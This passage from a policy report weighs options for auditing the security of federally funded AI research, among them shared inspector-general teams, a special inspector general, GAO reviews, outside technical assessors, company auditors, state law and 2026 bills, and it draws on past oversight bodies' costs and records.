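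The nearest precedent is the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC), which Congress set up in 2020 to oversee emergency spending. Its ten inspectors general coordinate their work and share a data analytics centre that looks for fraud. The committee estimates that the government could have saved almost $80 billion if it had used such analytics to prevent pandemic fraud, according to Global Government Forum's *US pandemic accountability committee gets funding to continue work to 2034*. This estimate does not measure the committee's own results.

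The committee was due to close in September 2025, but the One Big Beautiful Bill gave it $88 million and extended it to 2034 (Route Fifty, *Fraud-fighting oversight committee gets a life extension in Trump’s ‘big, beautiful bill’*, 2025). Spread evenly over nine years, that is just under $10 million a year, about twice the cost of the ten-person AI team.

The same law extended the committee's jurisdiction to the programmes the law funds, according to PRAC's *Report to Congress* (2026). Those programmes include AI work at the Department of Energy, so the committee may already have authority to examine some of the Genesis Mission's funding. But the committee's experience is in finding improper payments, and it would need different specialists to test who can copy a model.

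*Senate Report 118-186* describes a 2024 bill that would have created a permanent committee to help inspectors general oversee spending that is vulnerable to fraud. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. A new version could add computer security to the committee's work.

Offices that share staff would still have separate legal powers, so an engineer who learns something at an energy laboratory may not be free to use it in a defence audit, especially if the information is secret. Written agreements could settle most such questions in advance. A harder problem is that an administration could block a shared team's single budget more easily than several separate ones, and the White House has already withheld money from CIGIE. Congress could reduce this risk, but not remove it, by placing the team in a large OIG and funding it through that office's own account.

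A team shared by several inspectors general is probably the best answer to the shortage of specialists. If five offices each hired two engineers, they would compete for the same few people, and each office would lose half its expertise when one engineer resigned.

### A special inspector general

The best-known recent precedent is the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which Congress created in 2008. It belonged to no department, and no agency head could cancel its audits. It could follow a project from the Department of Defense to the State Department without asking another inspector general to take over, according to SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025). A similar office for AI could examine a model that the Pentagon pays for, an energy laboratory trains and a university tests.

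Special inspectors general have reported large financial returns:

| | Iraq reconstruction | Afghanistan reconstruction | 2008 bank rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the office | $245 million | $677 million through fiscal year 2023 | About $390 million through fiscal year 2021 |
| Reported financial benefit | Nearly $2 billion | $4.6 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Benefit per dollar | About $8 | Just under $7 | $29 |

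The Iraq figures come from *SIGIR releases its final report*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The Afghanistan cost comes from SIGAR's *Fiscal Year 2025 OMB Budget Submission* (2023). Including the cost of SIGAR's last two years would lower its ratio somewhat. The cost of the bank-rescue office is derived from its own claim that it had returned 29 times its budgets.

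These returns are a poor guide to what an AI office could achieve. The Afghanistan total includes potential savings as well as money the government recovered. The bank-rescue office made most of its recoveries through criminal and civil cases. By the end of 2023, its work had led to the prosecution of 476 people, including 75 bankers who went to prison, according to SIGTARP's *Letter from the Special Inspector General*. In 2021 it worked on 90 per cent of its investigations with other agencies, which deserve some of the credit. Investigations took up 65 of its 74 planned positions that year, and its auditors completed three reports. An AI office would spend much more of its time on technical audits, which recover little money even when they prevent a theft.

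The Afghanistan office's record also shows how little an auditor can do about decisions already made. The office published nearly 900 reports and other products, made almost 1,500 recommendations, and found at least $26 billion of waste. Its investigations led to 171 criminal convictions, but the reconstruction still failed. Congress had begun paying for the reconstruction in 2002, six years before it created the office, and the office's first appropriation was only $2 million. A late start would do more damage in AI, because copied model weights, unlike some misspent money, cannot be recovered.

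Independence also did not guarantee SIGAR access to records. After American troops left Afghanistan in 2021, the State Department argued that SIGAR no longer had jurisdiction over aid to the country and refused to provide information the department considered sensitive. SIGAR called the refusal unlawful and reported it to Congress, but the dispute was still unresolved in September 2023.

A new office also has to defend its findings. SIGAR reported that a Pentagon task force had spent about $43 million on a natural gas filling station, while the Department of Defense put the cost at less than $10 million. POGO's *What is Going on Behind the Attacks on SIGAR?* concluded that critics were treating the office unfairly. An AI office could expect similar disputes over whether a weakness its engineers found would let anyone steal a model.

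Temporary appointments like those at the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) would help with hiring, because an engineer might accept a year or two of public service without wanting a federal career. Most of SIGAR's staff had such appointments, usually for 13 months at a time, and the office could pay bonuses of up to 25 per cent to keep people. But many employees left as its closure approached, and bonuses of that size would still leave pay well below what AI companies offer.

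Cost is the main argument against a special inspector general for AI. In fiscal year 2023, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction had 122 employees and a budget of $35.2 million, enough to run a 25-person AI audit team for about three years. A new office would have to spend some of its money on lawyers, administrators and computers that existing offices already have. If Congress gave the post the usual terms, the President could also dismiss its head, as he dismissed other inspectors general in 2025. The extra cost could be worthwhile if federal AI research grew to many billions of dollars a year across many agencies. While the research remains at its present size, a shared team could start sooner and spend more of the money on engineers.

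### A lead inspector general

Congress could have one existing inspector general coordinate audits that span several agencies. The others would keep their own jurisdiction but agree on a common plan. Federal law already uses this model for overseas military operations. The chair of CIGIE chooses a lead from the inspectors general of the Department of Defense, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development. In Afghanistan, the lead inspector general's working group on fraud helped coordinate criminal investigations, according to SIGAR.

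The intelligence agencies' inspectors general used a similar arrangement when they audited AI with a common set of steps. A lead inspector general for the Genesis Mission could write such steps for testing access to model weights. If a university's researchers used a laboratory's model, the inspectors general of the NSF and the Department of Energy could then test access at the university and the laboratory at the same time.

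Appointing a coordinating inspector general would cost little, but the coordinator could not make another office do the work or hand over its staff. The energy inspector general would be the natural choice to coordinate oversight of the Genesis Mission, but the post was vacant and the office was shrinking. The defence office is much larger, but the Secretary of Defense can stop some of its audits. Congress could strengthen the arrangement by requiring a joint audit plan and a public report every year, and by funding the few people needed to write them.

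### What a hypothetical government AI project would need

Hastings-Woodhouse asks what auditors could do if the government itself were building the most powerful AI systems. The project she imagines would be much more dangerous than the Genesis Mission, which has hundreds of separate research projects and many specialised models.

If the project were a defence contract, the Pentagon's inspector general could oversee it. The law lets inspectors general investigate a "substantial and specific danger to the public health and safety", which Hastings-Woodhouse thinks might cover catastrophic risks from AI. She warns that the wording could be hard to apply when experts dispute how likely or imminent those risks are. GAO could also review the project, as it did Operation Warp Speed, the government's programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines.

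Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either body has the necessary expertise, so she proposes an internal audit team to check whether staff follow the project's safety rules and whether the rules work. The team could draw on independent groups such as METR, which tests frontier models, and copy the Anthropic team that looks for ways the company's own safety methods could fail. A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe before each major step, such as training a larger model or starting to use it inside the project.

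An internal team that worked for the project's leaders would have the same conflict of interest that Congress tried to remove from federal auditing in 1978. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a special inspector general with technical staff could do the work, which would avoid the conflict. She also wants a board of technical experts with legal authority to stop the project from training or using a model, a power that no inspector general has.

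One of her models, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, would suit the existing laboratories better than the board she proposes. It is an independent agency with up to five expert members that oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The department must let the agency into those sites and respond to its recommendations, but can reject them. Congress could create a similar board for AI security at the laboratories. It would have expertise that most auditors lack, but it would give the laboratories another overseer and would need some of the same scarce specialists.

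### A larger role for GAO

Congress could require GAO to review the security of federally funded AI research every year instead of waiting for a committee to ask. The President cannot dismiss GAO's head for an unwelcome report.

The bank rescue shows that GAO can keep up this kind of work. GAO audited the programme's financial statements every year for 15 years. It also made more than 70 recommendations in other audits, and the Treasury carried out most of them. GAO did this alongside the special inspector general, who concentrated on crime.

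However, financial statements follow established accounting standards, while the methods for stealing or poisoning a model change quickly. An annual mandate would prevent a wait as long as the one for GAO's review of Responsible AI, but GAO would still need engineers if it wanted to test computers as well as read policies. It might do better to compare agencies' rules and track whether the agencies fix known problems, leaving most of the technical tests to inspectors general.

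### Outside technical assessors

Federally funded research and development centres already have many of the people and secure buildings that inspectors general lack. A federal agency sponsors each centre, and a university or nonprofit usually runs it. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) would have four of these centres test frontier models for the government. The four include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

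The proposal responds to Executive Order 14409, which lets the NSA's director help set the tests and judge the results. Under the proposal, a developer would submit its model voluntarily, and the Department of Defense would assign it to a centre. The centre's staff would test the model on isolated computers and report the result as above the threshold, below it or undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the final decision.

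The government already separates testing from decisions in this way when it buys cloud computing. Independent assessors examine a company's security, and agency officials decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The Software Engineering Institute also helped the Pentagon design its cybersecurity certification for defence contractors.

The proposal is about what models can do, not the security of the laboratories that hold them, but an inspector general could use the centres in much the same way. The centres' engineers would test a laboratory's defences, and the auditors would decide what the results meant and publish as much as secrecy allowed. Many of the engineers already have clearances, so the office could spend fewer months waiting for them.

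The Federation of American Scientists argues that the centres would be neutral because AI developers do not fund them. That argument is weaker for audits of government research, because the centres depend on the agencies that sponsor them. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are themselves such centres. An inspector general could reduce this conflict of interest by hiring another department's centre, but that department would probably have to agree, because sponsors restrict the outside work their centres can take.

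The proposal's rough cost estimate is $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. Even $20 million is more than a fifth of the energy inspector general's 2026 budget. An office could instead buy a few thousand hours of an existing centre's time for closer to $1 million a year, because it would not need a programme of that size.

### Company auditors and state law

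On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord that nobody can enforce in court. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

Company auditors could examine the original weights in a company's private data centre, which inspectors general usually cannot. But if the company lent the model to a national laboratory, its auditors would have no right to inspect the laboratory's copy, the vetting of government researchers or a classified network. They would also work for the company, which might not share their report with an inspector general.

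State law has a similar gap. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and how they use outside assessors. Auditors could check whether developers do what they published. But a state generally cannot regulate a federal facility directly, even one that a contractor runs, unless Congress allows it. The law therefore helps less with models at national laboratories than with a company's own models.

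Federal agencies could close part of the gap through their agreements with companies. Before a laboratory accepted a model, its department could require the company to provide its latest security audit and give the inspector general the right to see the evidence behind it. Mitch and colleagues describe a broader scheme, in which the government would authorise developers for federal use only if they met security standards and passed regular outside audits. They expect it to provide a medium level of security, because it would cover only companies that want federal business and very strict rules might drive some of them away.

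### Bills before Congress in 2026

Congress has considered creating a new inspector general in 2026, though its job would be to fight fraud across federal programmes. The House passed the Fraud Prevention and Accountability Act, H.R. 8312, by 240 votes to 181 on June 10, according to Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 578* (2026). The bill would place the inspector general within the Treasury and require the Treasury to share data with other agencies and some private organisations. It needs the Senate's approval to become law.

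Many Democrats opposed the anti-fraud overhaul because they feared it would give the administration more political influence over inspectors general and put personal data at risk, as Government Executive's *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence* (2026) reported. A bill for an AI inspector general could face the same objection about independence. The fraud office's data might help auditors find a researcher who hid foreign income, but the office's main task has little to do with protecting models.

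Two other bills deal with AI companies' internal use of their models. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, describe both:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
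- **The AI Incident Reporting Act**, introduced in June 2026, would require reports on some models that companies use only internally, including those that can greatly speed up AI research.

The provisions that Fist and colleagues describe place duties on companies, not on inspectors general. But if the FRONTIER Act became law, the Commerce Department's inspector general could audit how well the department protected the reports and whether anyone acted on them. The reports would be a target for spies because they could reveal weaknesses in the most capable models.

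Congress could put an instruction to audit federally funded AI research, and the money to do it, into the 2027 energy spending bill, which was still unfinished in late November. It does not need a separate bill.
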